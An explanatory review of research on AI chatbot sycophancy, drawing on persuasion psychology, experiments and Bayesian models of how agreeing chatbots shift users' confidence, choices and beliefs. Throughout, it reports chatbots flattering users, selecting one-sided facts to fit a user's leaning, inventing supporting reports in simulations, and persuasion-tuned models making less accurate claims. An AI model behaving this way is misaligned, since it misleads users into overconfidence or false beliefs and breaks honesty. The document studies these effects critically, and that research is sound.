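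People can notice bad evidence. When Schellens and colleagues (2017) asked laypeople to think aloud while judging arguments, most of the problems the participants raised concerned whether an argument was relevant and appropriate to its claim. But these participants had been asked to judge arguments, whereas the Nijmegen students were reading about an exam, and someone who asks an assistant about a café is thinking about the café rather than the quality of the argument.

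If the man reads in the same way, he will probably notice when the assistant offers a reason he doesn't care about, such as being able to choose the crockery, but he may not notice that its estimate of his profits comes from one successful café in another city. A test that used the crockery as its weak reason would show that he was thinking about what he read, but not whether he was checking if it was true.

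### Whether cues and arguments differ

Kruglanski and Thompson (1999), in *Persuasion by a Single Route*, use an example to support their claim that cues and arguments are both just evidence. An environmental specialist, Dr Smith, says that freon in household appliances destroys the ozone layer and should be prohibited. A listener who believes that we should prohibit anything that thins the ozone layer needs only Smith's claim about freon to reach the same conclusion. A listener who has no opinion about the ozone layer, but believes that experts are right, needs only to know that Smith is an expert. On the usual account, the first listener took the central route and the second took the peripheral one. Kruglanski and Thompson think both listeners reasoned in the same way, by combining a general belief with a piece of evidence to draw a conclusion.

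They compare cues and arguments to Tylenol caplets and tablets. One pill may contain a larger dose than another, but its shape makes no difference to how the drug works. Likewise, whether evidence concerns the source or the subject, its length, clarity and perceived relevance determine how much effort it takes to use and how far it persuades.

This gives another explanation for the 1981 results. The students learned about the source in a few words, but had to follow eight arguments in a recording. Those with nothing at stake may have used the source because it was easy to take in. If so, a long and complicated account of someone's qualifications should influence motivated people most, and a simple argument should be able to persuade people making little effort. Kruglanski and Thompson report new data consistent with their view and cite an experiment by Daniel Howard that also fits it. Howard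 found that people who were distracted, uninvolved or little inclined to effortful thought were persuaded more by the familiar proverb "don't put all your eggs in one basket" than by the same argument in less familiar words, "don't risk everything on a single venture."

Defenders of the two-route theory can answer that Petty and Cacioppo never required cues to be simple, and always allowed the same feature to serve as a cue for one person and an argument for another. They can also point to evidence on how long attitudes last, since the theory predicts that attitudes based on arguments last longer. Kruglanski and Thompson reply that some of this evidence is ambiguous. In a 1985 study, students who expected the exam at their own university still held their new attitudes 10 to 14 days later, while students who expected it elsewhere did not. But the researchers had paired the strong arguments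 with a prestigious source and the weak arguments with an unimpressive one, so the lasting attitudes could have rested on the arguments, the source or both.

The useful part of this objection for experiments on assistants is its warning about effort. A verdict such as "You should open the café" takes a second to read and often comes before the reasons, which take longer. If hurried users respond to the verdict and ignore the reasons, that may be only because the verdict was easier to read. A fairer test would compare the verdict with a reason of the same length in the same position, such as "The station would bring customers."

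Shelly Chaiken and her colleagues identified a different weakness in the usual design, and Kruglanski and Thompson describe the same weakness. In half of the groups, the source and the arguments conflict, because an expert gives weak arguments or a non-expert gives strong ones. Careful readers may then ignore the source's expertise, which would hide any effect it has when the two point the same way. In an agreeing reply, the verdict and the reasons nearly always point the same way, so both could add to the reply's persuasiveness even for a user who reads every word.

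### Poor reasons from AI systems

Some experiments have tested whether people notice when an AI system's reasons are empty, invalid or merely long. Work on empty reasons dates back to a 1978 study in which Ellen Langer and colleagues asked people at a photocopier to let someone go ahead of them. "Because I have to make copies" explains nothing, but for a small request it worked about as well as a real reason. For a larger request it worked no better than giving no reason. Psychologists call such explanations *placebic*. Eiband and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, found that placebic explanations from a computer system earned about as much trust as real ones. This finding concerns trust in a system, which is different from certainty about a decision. Langer's result for the larger request also suggests that empty reasons may lose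 their effect when more is at stake.

Danry and colleagues (2025) came closer to separating the effect of a verdict from the effect of its reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models*, people judged whether news headlines were true after an AI system had classified them, with or without an explanation. When the system was wrong, a deceptive explanation misled people more than the wrong classification alone. Deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones. But people found logically invalid explanations less credible and were misled less by them.

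That last result seems to conflict with the Nijmegen experiment, where students overlooked bad evidence. The tasks may explain the difference. Danry's participants were deciding whether a headline was true, which gave them a reason to examine the support for it. It may also be easier to see that a conclusion doesn't follow from a reason than to realise that new tutorials might have raised the grades. Neither skill would help someone spot false facts in a well-argued explanation.

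Length seems to affect readers of AI text much as it affected the uninvolved students in 1984. In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Steyvers and colleagues showed people a language model's answers to factual questions, with explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers, even though the answers were no more accurate, and didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

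In these experiments people judged a system or its answers, whereas the man with the café is judging his own plan. To test his case, a researcher could tell some users "You should open the café" and then give reasons that vary independently in how attractive they are and how well the evidence supports them. Other users would get the same reasons without the verdict. If attractive reasons made users surer even when the evidence was bad, and the verdict made no difference, the reasons would be persuading users, who would be thinking mostly about whether they liked what the reasons promised. If users missed bad evidence only when the verdict came first, the agreement itself would be making them less careful.

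## Experiments that separate reasons from validation

In *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) found that a brief conversation with an agreeing chatbot made people's political views more extreme and more certain, even though most adults have been hearing arguments about issues like guns and abortion for years. They ran three experiments with 3,285 people in total. In the last one, they compared agreeing chatbots that gave facts with ones that only validated the user, to test whether validation alone was enough to produce this effect.

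### Agreeing chatbots with and without facts

Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, describes the experiments. In the first, 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with OpenAI's GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with the model, which had no special instructions. For a second group, the researchers told the model to validate and affirm the person's views, and for a third, to question those views and open the person up to alternatives. A control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation. In the second experiment, 1,019 people discussed abortion, immigration or universal healthcare with the newer GPT-5.

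The control group makes it possible to tell whether agreement hardened people's views or disagreement softened them. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that both happened. With the agreeing chatbot, extremity rose by 2.68 percentage points and certainty by 4.04 points. With the disagreeing chatbot, extremity fell by 2.28 points. These changes are small, roughly like going from 70 to 73 or 74 on a hundred-point scale, but they came from a single short conversation. The model without special instructions did not make views significantly more extreme, although the researchers had expected it to.

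The third experiment had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. The researchers left out the uninstructed chatbot and made two versions of each of the others, one that gave facts and one that didn't. When talking to someone who supports gun control, the agreeing chatbot with facts might say that states with stricter laws tend to have fewer gun deaths, while the one without facts might say that the person is right to care about safety and has clearly thought about the issue.

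People who talked to the agreeing chatbot that gave facts ended up more extreme than people who talked to the disagreeing chatbot that gave facts. People who talked to the two chatbots without facts did not differ in this way. Rathje and colleagues concluded that the one-sided facts were responsible for the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation was responsible for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

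This is the most direct evidence so far on which part of an agreeing reply persuades people. The agreeing chatbot without facts still took the user's side and offered validation. If either were enough to harden an opinion, that chatbot should have left people more extreme than the one that contradicted them, but it did not. The result is also hard to reconcile with the self-validation hypothesis, which holds that agreement makes people trust the reasoning they have already done. On that hypothesis, agreement without facts should still harden the opinion of someone who has argued about abortion for twenty years, because they already have plenty of reasoning to trust.

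But political opinions may be a poor test of a verdict's effect. A supporter of gun control already knows that millions of people agree, so an assistant's agreement adds little. The man who wants to open a café has heard mainly from his partner, who is against it, so "You should open the café" might be the first agreement he has heard.

The comparison between the two chatbots that gave facts also can't show whether one made people more extreme or the other made them less extreme. Comparing each with the control group would settle this. The agreeing chatbot made people more extreme in the earlier experiments, but those experiments didn't separate facts from validation.

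Validation may still have had an effect, even though the chatbots without facts did not differ detectably. The effects in question are only two or three points, and if the five groups were equal in size, each had about 240 people, which may be too few to detect a difference of a point or two.

Reasons also include moral arguments, which don't need facts. For example, a chatbot that avoids facts could still argue against gun control by saying "People have a right to defend their families." If the chatbots without facts made arguments like this, the experiment showed that moral arguments and validation together had little effect on extremity, which is a broader finding than one about validation alone.

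Validation may explain one result better. Agreeing chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. A chatbot that keeps affirming someone's opinions implies that they are clever, which facts about immigration do not. Fogg and Nass similarly found that empty praise from a computer raised people's ratings of their own performance. So validation might change what people think of themselves while hardly changing what they think about gun control.

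### Thirty decisions and a typical chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) studied people's decisions, often with money at stake. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each ten tasks drawn at random from a set of thirty. They took the set from an earlier study by other economists to avoid the charge of choosing tasks that suited their hypothesis. In one task, people divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund. In others, they decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, estimated somebody's tax bill, or chose how many dull counting jobs to commit to at 25 cents each.

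People read about a task and said which way they were leaning. Some then made their final choice right away, while others first spent about three minutes with a chatbot running on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2. Each chat began with a message that described the task and stated the person's leaning. Both versions of the chatbot had instructions that imitated consumer products such as ChatGPT, but one also had a line telling it to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it. The experiment produced about 10,000 chats and about 5,000 decisions that people made without a chat.

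Conlon and Schwardmann's main measure is *divergence*, the gap between the average choices of people who started out leaning in opposite directions. Suppose that people leaning towards the stock fund put $650 into it on average, and people leaning towards savings put $350 into it, a gap of $300. If a chatbot pushes everyone further the way they were already leaning, the averages might become $680 and $320. The gap has then widened to $360, so choices have diverged. If the averages instead become $620 and $380, the gap has narrowed to $240, and choices have converged.

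The tasks used different units, so the researchers measured every choice in standard deviations of the choices made by people who had no chat. Without a chat, the gap between the two groups averaged 1.03 standard deviations. The table shows how each chatbot changed that gap and people's confidence.

| Measure | Typical chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the chatbot's reasons that supported the user's leaning | 62% | 77% |
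| Change in choices, people leaning towards a higher number | −0.11 | −0.01 |
| Change in choices, people leaning towards a lower number | +0.10 | +0.02 |
| Change in the gap between their choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Change in the gap between their confidence in each direction | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Change in certainty of having made the best choice, where no answer was correct | +0.13 | +0.20 |

The typical chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by about a fifth. The more sycophantic chatbot narrowed it by only 0.03, which was not significantly different from zero. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82 per cent expected a sycophantic chatbot to push choices apart.

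The typical chatbot was sycophantic. In all thirty tasks, it agreed with users more than it disagreed, on average, and flattered them more than it criticised them. But it also raised a fair number of reasons on the other side. One participant who was leaning towards a lot of counting jobs asked how long each would take. The chatbot estimated one to two minutes, and worked out that twenty jobs would mean 20 to 40 minutes of counting for $5. When the participant said that this sounded tedious, the chatbot suggested committing to fewer, and the participant settled on ten. When another participant was leaning towards fewer jobs, the more sycophantic chatbot praised the plan, agreed that counting was tedious and told the person to trust their instinct.

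People's certainty followed a different pattern from their choices. After each decision, they said how sure they were that the right answer lay on the side they had chosen. For instance, someone who sent a stranger more than $1.50 said how sure they were that the right amount was above $1.50. The more sycophantic chatbot pushed the two groups' confidence apart by 0.12 standard deviations but left their choices about as far apart as they were with no chat, so measuring only choices would have missed this effect.

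Both chatbots made people more confident that they had chosen well. In the 23 tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic one raised their confidence more. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, people who used the typical chatbot had some reason to feel more confident, because their errors shrank by 0.12 standard deviations. People who used the more sycophantic chatbot gained at least as much confidence, but the evidence that they became more accurate is weaker. Their errors shrank by 0.10 standard deviations in the simplest analysis, and by a statistically insignificant 0.04 after the researchers accounted for differences between people and between tasks.

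These findings conflict less with the political experiments than they first appear to. An ordinary chatbot did not make people significantly more extreme in either study, and a chatbot instructed to take the user's side made them more certain in both. Conlon and Schwardmann describe the political results more cautiously than the original abstract does. They write that strongly agreeing or disagreeing models sometimes shifted attitudes, while Rathje and colleagues report that disagreeing chatbots lowered both extremity and certainty.

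The remaining difference may come from how much people already knew. Hardly anyone has a settled view on how many counting jobs to accept, so almost anything a chatbot mentions could be new to them. On abortion, people have usually heard the other side's points and have answers to them. The café case is somewhere in between, because the man has thought about it for months and knows the restaurant trade but may know very little about commercial leases.

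### Which part of the conversation predicted choices

One extra line of instructions made the chatbot raise more reasons on the user's side, give fewer facts, agree more and flatter more. Comparing the two versions therefore can't show which of these changes stopped choices from converging, so Conlon and Schwardmann looked for the answer in the transcripts.

They listed 201 considerations that might bear on the thirty decisions, such as the hourly rate for counting or the chance that the stock fund would fall. They had a language model mark which of these the chatbot raised in each conversation and rate the chatbot's agreement and flattery from 1 to 9. Then they tested how well each of the three features predicted the gap between the groups' choices when the other two stayed the same. They appear to have put all three on a common scale. A larger number in the table means choices were further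 apart when the chatbot showed more of that feature.

| Feature of the chatbot's replies | Typical chatbot | More sycophantic chatbot | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reasons supporting the user | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Agreement | 0.16 | 0.08 (not significant) | 0.12 |
| Flattery | 0.04 (not significant) | 0.14 | 0.04 (not significant) |

The share of supporting reasons was the best predictor in every column. Flattery was the worst predictor for the typical chatbot and for the two chatbots combined, the result Conlon and Schwardmann emphasise. With the more sycophantic chatbot, however, flattery predicted choices and agreement no longer clearly did. That chatbot agreed with people so consistently that its agreement may have varied too little for the analysis to detect an effect. Still, the table doesn't support a general claim that flattery makes no difference.

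The researchers also counted reasons on each side. With the typical chatbot, each additional supporting reason went with a gap about 0.32 standard deviations wider, and each additional opposing reason with a gap about 0.24 narrower. The two figures were not significantly different in size. This suggests that what matters is roughly the number of reasons for the user's view minus the number against it, which is how we measured one-sidedness in the café replies. (One sentence in the paper says that choices converged less when the chatbot raised a greater share of opposing arguments, but the tables show the reverse.)

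A chatbot that gave more supporting reasons brought people closer together, which is odd if supporting and opposing reasons count about equally. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that users expect a chatbot to lean their way and allow for it. They found little support for other explanations. Convergence was no greater in longer chats or in chats where the chatbot asked more questions, so extra time to think probably wasn't the cause. They also tested whether support makes criticism easier to accept, but opposing reasons were no more effective when the chatbot had also given more supporting ones.

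All these results about separate features are correlations, and the user's own behaviour could produce them. Suppose a user is determined to put everything into the stock fund. They spend the chat explaining why stocks always recover, the chatbot repeats their points, and they invest the full $1,000. The transcript would contain a high share of supporting reasons and the choice would be extreme, but the chatbot might not have influenced that choice.

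The researchers also rated the chatbot's first reply to each standard opening message, because a person's later arguments can't affect that reply. Tasks in which that reply contained a higher share of supporting reasons still showed less convergence. But so did tasks in which it was more agreeable or more flattering, so this check supports the claim that sycophancy as a whole matters but doesn't show which part does.

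Flattery might also look weak because it is hard to measure. Conlon and Schwardmann had research assistants rate 160 of the conversations. Two raters agreed on whether the chatbot had raised a given consideration about 73 per cent of the time, but their flattery ratings correlated at only 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The language model's flattery ratings correlated somewhat better with the research assistants' ratings, at 0.45. A feature that raters can't identify consistently will predict choices badly even if it affects those choices. An experiment that adds a compliment to some replies and not others would avoid this problem, because the researchers would know who had received one.

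### Whether users want more sycophancy

If users prefer whatever makes them overconfident, companies have a commercial reason to supply it. The experiments seem to disagree on whether they do.

| Study | What the researchers compared | Which chatbot users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Rathje and colleagues | A chatbot that agreed and one that challenged the user | The agreeing one, which they also chose more often |
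| Cheng and colleagues | A sycophantic and a non-sycophantic AI on personal conflicts | The sycophantic one, which they were keener to go on using |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | A more sycophantic chatbot and a typical one | The typical one, by a small margin |

In the first two studies, the alternative was a chatbot that withheld agreement or argued back. Conlon and Schwardmann's typical chatbot already agreed with people and flattered them, so their experiment tested whether users wanted even more. On five-point scales, users rated the more sycophantic version slightly lower, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 for enjoyment. The choice between GPT-5.2 and the older GPT-4o made a 0.18-point difference to usefulness ratings, more than twice the effect of the added sycophancy. The results of all three studies would make sense if people liked being agreed with up to a point and current products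 were already close to that point.

The kind of sycophancy may matter as well as the amount. Rehani and colleagues had people read conversations between a chatbot and a user and rate the chatbot. They found that perceived sycophancy had three parts: uncritical agreement, excitement, and obsequiousness, which covers excessive flattery and seeming eager to please. Readers thought better of chatbots that seemed excited and worse of chatbots that seemed obsequious, and their reaction to uncritical agreement was mixed. A chatbot that becomes both more excited and more obsequious could therefore end up no more popular. However, the readers were judging someone else's conversation, and people may spot and dislike flattery more easily when someone else receives it.

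In the political experiments, people's enjoyment depended on validation, while the extremity and certainty of their opinions depended on facts. If a company made its assistant less validating, it might see user satisfaction fall and assume that it had dealt with overconfidence, even though the assistant was still choosing the same one-sided facts that appear to affect users' opinions.

### Whether a list of facts works as a cue

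The political experiments do not establish that people took the central route, because Rathje and colleagues compared chatbots that gave facts with chatbots that gave none, without varying the quality of the facts. The 1984 exam experiment showed that a longer list of arguments can persuade people who have nothing at stake, even when the arguments are weak. Users might likewise accept a chatbot's verdict because reciting statistics makes it seem well informed, without considering what the statistics show.

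The results from the disagreeing chatbots don't rule out that users took the statistics only as a sign of expertise. Such users would become more confident when a well-informed chatbot agreed with them and less confident when it disagreed. Facts for and against gun control would then move them in different directions, as they did in the experiment, even if the facts themselves didn't persuade them.

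An argument-quality test could separate the two explanations. Users who are thinking of opening a café would all read "You should open the café" followed by six facts. For half of them, the facts would concern the number of commuters, the rent and the takings of similar cafés nearby. For the other half, the facts would concern the history of espresso and the world's largest coffee exporters. If both groups became equally sure that they should open the café, the facts would be working as a surface cue.

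In Conlon and Schwardmann's transcripts, supporting reasons were associated with about the same amount of divergence however many checkable facts the chatbot stated, and more facts were associated with choices that were closer together. If facts worked mainly by making the chatbot seem authoritative, its support should have had more effect in conversations where it stated more of them. This is some indirect evidence that, at least in unfamiliar decisions, people don't seem to treat facts simply as a sign that the chatbot is right to agree with them. The evidence is again correlational, and the chatbot gave facts on both sides.

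Factual claims also matter when AI tries to change people's minds. In 2025 Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues published experiments in which nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with language models. The models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims in a conversation, but the training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. People may have been persuaded by false claims because they responded to the number of claims without considering them closely. Or they may have thought about each claim but had no way to know it was false, as the Nijmegen students thought about higher grades without noticing the flaw in the evidence.

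In 2024, Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that when people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with an AI that argued against it, their belief fell by about 20 per cent on average, and the reduction had not faded two months later. In follow-up work they told the model to persuade people without facts or evidence, and most of the effect disappeared. The two-month result is hard to explain if the facts were only a cue, because the two-route theory predicts that attitudes based on cues fade sooner.

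However, believers in a conspiracy theory have a strong motive to examine facts that contradict them, and the model was responding to the specific evidence each person had offered. Users may examine facts less closely when the facts support their view. Clark and colleagues found that people scrutinized an agreeing message less when it came from an expert, and users can easily mistake a chatbot that cites statistics for one. The same list of facts might therefore persuade by the central route when it contradicts the user's view, but partly as a cue when it supports that view.

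## When agreement counts as evidence

A good adviser approves of good plans more often than bad ones, so the man has some reason to become more confident when an assistant tells him "You should open the café." How much more confident he should be depends on how often the assistant would say the same to someone with a bad plan, and he can calculate it with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence.

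### What a bare verdict is worth

Suppose the man thinks the café has a 0.60 probability of succeeding. The odds are then 0.60 to 0.40, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies these odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which compares how probable the evidence would be in each case:

new odds = old odds × (probability of agreement if the café would succeed ÷ probability of agreement if it would fail)

If the assistant agrees with 90 per cent of people whose plans would succeed and 20 per cent of people whose plans would fail, the likelihood ratio is 4.5. The new odds are 1.5 × 4.5 = 6.75, a probability of about 0.87. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 100 people with plans as promising as his, 60 would succeed and 40 would fail. The assistant agrees with 54 of the 60 and 8 of the 40, so 54 of the 62 people it agrees with would succeed.

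| Agrees if the plan is good | Agrees if the plan is bad | Belief after agreement | Belief after disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 70% | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.60 | It never disagrees |

The second assistant's agreement is weak evidence, and the third's is no evidence. He learns much more from the second assistant's rare disagreements than from its agreement.

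The man can't see which assistant he has. If he assumes he has the first but actually has the second, he will move his estimate to 0.87 when he should have moved it to 0.66. The second assistant agrees with 82 of the 100 people, and only 54 of those 82 would succeed. If all 82 made his mistake, they would be overconfident by 21 percentage points on average, although their only error was a false belief about the assistant.

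Suppose instead that he is unsure, and thinks it equally likely that he has the first assistant or the one that always agrees. Agreement should then raise his belief in the café to 0.70. It should also make him trust the assistant less, lowering the probability that he has the discerning assistant from 0.50 to 0.38, because a flatterer is more likely to agree. But if he thinks a bad assistant would guess at random, agreement should make him trust the assistant slightly more. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (Cheng and Reshidi, 2026) cites theoretical work by Gentzkow and colleagues on the danger of this second kind of inference. People who judge a source's accuracy by whether it agrees with their own reasoning come to trust like-minded sources too much, even when that reasoning is only slightly biased.

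### What selected reasons are worth

Now suppose the assistant gives no verdict but mentions three true facts the man didn't know: the nearest café has closed, the station is adding trains, and a large office is opening next door. Suppose also that the facts are independent, and that each is 1.5 times as likely to be true of a café that would succeed as of one that would fail. His odds rise from 1.5 to 1.5 × 1.5³, or about 5.1, and his belief rises from 0.60 to 0.84.

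That is correct if the assistant would have reported those facts whichever side they supported. But if it would have found three equally good points for opening a café that was going to fail, the three points are not evidence about whether his will succeed, and his belief should stay at 0.60.

Most cases fall in between, and the number of facts the assistant can choose from makes a large difference. Suppose each fact it looks up has a 60 per cent chance of favouring the café if the café would succeed and a 40 per cent chance if it would fail. If the assistant looks up three facts and all three are favourable, his belief that the café will succeed should rise from 0.60 to 0.84. If it looks up ten and reports only three favourable ones, his belief should rise to just 0.64, and with twenty it should hardly rise at all, even though he reads the same three true sentences in each case.

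Some reasons shouldn't make the man more confident, even when they come from an honest assistant. He told the assistant about his years in a restaurant and the shop by the station, so he had already counted both when he arrived at 0.60. If he becomes surer because the assistant repeats them, he has counted them twice.

Cheng and Reshidi illustrate selection with two people who ask about intermittent fasting. The first hopes it works, and the assistant replies that studies have found clear benefits for weight management. The second suspects a fad, and the assistant replies that studies find no clear advantage over ordinary calorie restriction. Both replies could be true, since a diet can work without working better than other diets. Each person gets a fair-sounding summary and never sees the one the other person got.

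### An experiment with selected examples

Batista and Griffiths (2026) model this problem in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. A user has some evidence, settles on a hypothesis that fits it, and tells a chatbot. An unbiased chatbot ignores the hypothesis and draws its next example from the world as it is, while a sycophantic one draws an example from the world as it would be if the hypothesis were true. The user doesn't know the example was chosen this way and treats it as independent evidence.

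Each user of the sycophantic chatbot grows more certain, but the group's average belief gets no closer to the truth. Suppose 100 people share evidence that makes one explanation 60 per cent likely and a rival 40 per cent likely. About 60 of them name the first explanation to the chatbot and 40 name the second. After seeing enough matching examples, 60 are sure of the first and 40 are sure of the second, so the average belief in the first is still 60 per cent. This happens even though nobody in the model avoids unwelcome evidence or wants to be right.

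To test the model, Batista and Griffiths adapted a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason published in 1960. They showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. Most people find a narrower rule, such as "increases by 2", more natural. In each of three rounds, people guessed the rule and rated how likely their guess was to be right. The first round used 2-4-6, and a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 supplied a new sequence for each of the other two.

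| Chatbot | How it chose sequences | People who found the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Random | From a fixed list of random even numbers, whatever the person guessed | 29.5% |
| Disconfirming | To fit the true rule but break the person's guess, such as 2-8-14 | 14.1% |
| Agreeable | No instructions about sequences, but told to validate the person's thinking enthusiastically | 11.8% |
| Confirming | To fit both the true rule and the person's guess, such as 8-10-12 | 8.4% |
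| Default | No instructions about how to choose | 5.9% |

People who saw random sequences found the rule five times as often as people who used the default chatbot. Their confidence fell by an average of 57 points on a hundred-point scale, while confidence rose by 5 points among users of the default chatbot and 9.5 among users of the confirming one. The confirming chatbot raised its users' confidence without giving any false examples.

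The disconfirming chatbot did less well than the model might lead one to expect, and did not beat the confirming chatbot by a statistically significant margin. One possible reason is that 2-8-14 rules out "increases by 2" but still fits "increases by the same amount each time", so a person could swap one narrow rule for another. Random numbers rule out many narrow rules at once. More people in the random group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating (16 per cent, against 2 per cent in the confirming group), but too few to explain the large gap in discovery between the two groups.

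The agreeable chatbot praised its users, who were no less likely to find the rule than users of the default chatbot. This fits the political experiments, in which one-sided facts affected opinions and validation mostly affected enjoyment. But each group had only about a hundred people, so 11.8 and 5.9 per cent are roughly twelve and six people.

The experiment also didn't measure what people believed about how the chatbot chose its sequences, though the model depends on an assumption about this. Someone who thought the sequences were a random sample should have become almost certain of "increases by 2" after seeing two more that went up by twos, but the gain was only 9.5 points. People may have had little room left on the scale, since the average rating in the random group must have started at 57 or higher to fall as far as it did. Or they may have partly allowed for the chatbot fitting its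 examples to their guesses. The task was also a five-minute number puzzle that didn't affect anyone's salary.

### How belief can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues modelled much longer conversations in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026). They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant who started using a chatbot for office tasks and within weeks believed he was trapped in a false universe.

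In their model, a user wonders whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. They are safe, but she starts at 50 per cent. Each round of conversation has four steps:

1. She states an opinion at random, in proportion to her belief. If she is 70 per cent sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70 per cent of the time.
2. The chatbot looks up two facts. Each has a 60 per cent chance of pointing to the truth and a 40 per cent chance of pointing away from it.
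3. An impartial chatbot reports one of the two facts at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever will most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, and will invent it if necessary.
4. She updates her belief by Bayes' rule.

The chatbot behaves sycophantically in a fixed share of rounds, but a "naive" user believes it is always impartial, so she gives every report a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she voices a doubt about vaccines and hears a report that supports it, the probability she gives to vaccines being dangerous rises from 0.50 to 0.60. That makes her more likely to voice the doubt again and hear more support for it. Once she has heard twelve more reports of danger than of safety, she is over 99 per cent sure, which Chandra and colleagues count as a catastrophic spiral.

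They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Almost no users spiralled with an impartial chatbot, but half did with one that was always sycophantic, and even sycophancy in one round out of ten raised the rate significantly. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, repeated the simulation with 50 rounds and found that 44.5 per cent of naive users spiralled when the chatbot was sycophantic 80 per cent of the time. A chatbot that made up reports at random, without trying to please anyone, caused fewer spirals, so invention alone doesn't explain the effect.

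Chandra and colleagues then prevented the sycophantic chatbot from inventing anything, so it could only choose between its two true facts. Fewer users spiralled, but the rate still rose with sycophancy because the chatbot could pick whichever fact agreed with the user. When vaccines are safe, only 40 per cent of facts point to danger, but the chance that at least one of two facts does is 64 per cent. A user who keeps voicing doubts will therefore hear about danger 64 per cent of the time. That is slightly more often than the 60 per cent she would hear from an impartial chatbot if vaccines really were dangerous, so the true facts she hears look like evidence that they are.

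The naive user is "ideal" only in that she calculates correctly, because she starts with a false belief about the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues also modelled an "informed" user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its reports but has to work out how often the chatbot is sycophantic. She spiralled far less often. The trade publication PPC Land notes that the chart of spiral rates for naive users runs up to 60 per cent, while the one for informed users stops at 1.5 per cent. In Konigsberg's shorter simulation, the informed user's rate stayed below 0.2 per cent.

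Probability theory predicts rates this low. Someone who starts at even odds and has correct assumptions will become 99 per cent confident in the wrong answer in at most about one conversation in a hundred, averaged over the levels of sycophancy she considers possible. Sycophancy in 10 to 50 per cent of rounds still raised the informed user's risk above that of someone with an impartial chatbot. Above 50 per cent, she noticed it quickly enough for the risk to fall. In the model, then, perfect reasoning doesn't protect a user who is wrong about the chatbot, and knowing how the chatbot works protects her well but not completely.

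An assistant can influence a person's decision even when the person knows exactly how it decides what to approve. Chandra and colleagues compare their result to *Bayesian persuasion*, an economic theory in which a prosecutor can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy. Suppose the man with the café plan will resign only if he is at least 80 per cent sure the plan is good, and he knows that his assistant approves of every good plan and 37.5 per cent of bad ones. If 60 of 100 people like him have good plans, the assistant approves of all 60, along with 15 of the 40 bad plans. Approval makes each of those 75 people exactly 80 per cent sure, so they all resign. They are right to be 80 per cent sure, but 15 of them lose a salary they would have kept if the assistant had approved only of good plans.

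An informed user can also avoid delusion without learning the truth. When the chatbot is very sycophantic, she discounts nearly everything it says, and her belief stays near 50 per cent. Konigsberg added a second conversation, in which the user talks to a friend who trusts her. When the chatbot was sycophantic 80 per cent of the time, the informed user's friend ended up with a belief in the truth 9.4 percentage points lower than if the user had talked to an impartial chatbot. When the user was naive, the difference was 9.8 points. Konigsberg describes this as bias that the informed user passes on. Much of it may instead be missing information, since an informed user who has learned little can't tell her friend much.

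The simulation leaves out nearly everything in the user's life except the chatbot. The simulated user has no doctor to ask and always knows exactly how strongly a fact bears on the question. The simulation's figures are therefore poor estimates of how many real users will spiral.

### Users who expect to hear agreement

Conlon and Schwardmann needed a model that could explain the opposite pattern, because the sycophantic chatbot in their experiment brought people's choices closer together. In their model, the assistant has an honest estimate of some quantity and shifts it in the direction the user leans. Users know the average size of this shift and subtract that average.

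Suppose the man expects the café to make £3,000 a month and his partner expects £1,000. They ask the same assistant separately. Its honest estimate is £2,000, but it shifts its answer by £500 towards what each of them expects, telling him £2,500 and his partner £1,500. If both expect that shift, they can each work out the honest estimate. If they then give it the same weight as their own opinion, he ends up at £2,500 and his partner at £1,500. The gap between them halves from £2,000 to £1,000, even though the assistant shifted its answers towards their opinions.

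| Actual shift | Shift they expect | His final estimate | His partner's final estimate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | – | £3,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |
| £500 | £500 | £2,500 | £1,500 | £1,000 |
| £500 | None | £2,750 | £1,250 | £1,500 |
| £1,500 | £500 | £3,000 | £1,000 | £2,000 |

In general, where *w* is the weight users give the advice:

change in gap = *w* × [2 × (actual shift − expected shift) − original gap]

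When users expect the right amount of sycophancy, the first part of the bracket is zero and the gap shrinks no matter how large the shift is. Extra sycophancy influences them only if they don't expect it, as in the last row. That row resembles the experiment's result, where choices were about as far apart after a chat with the more sycophantic chatbot as they were without a chat.

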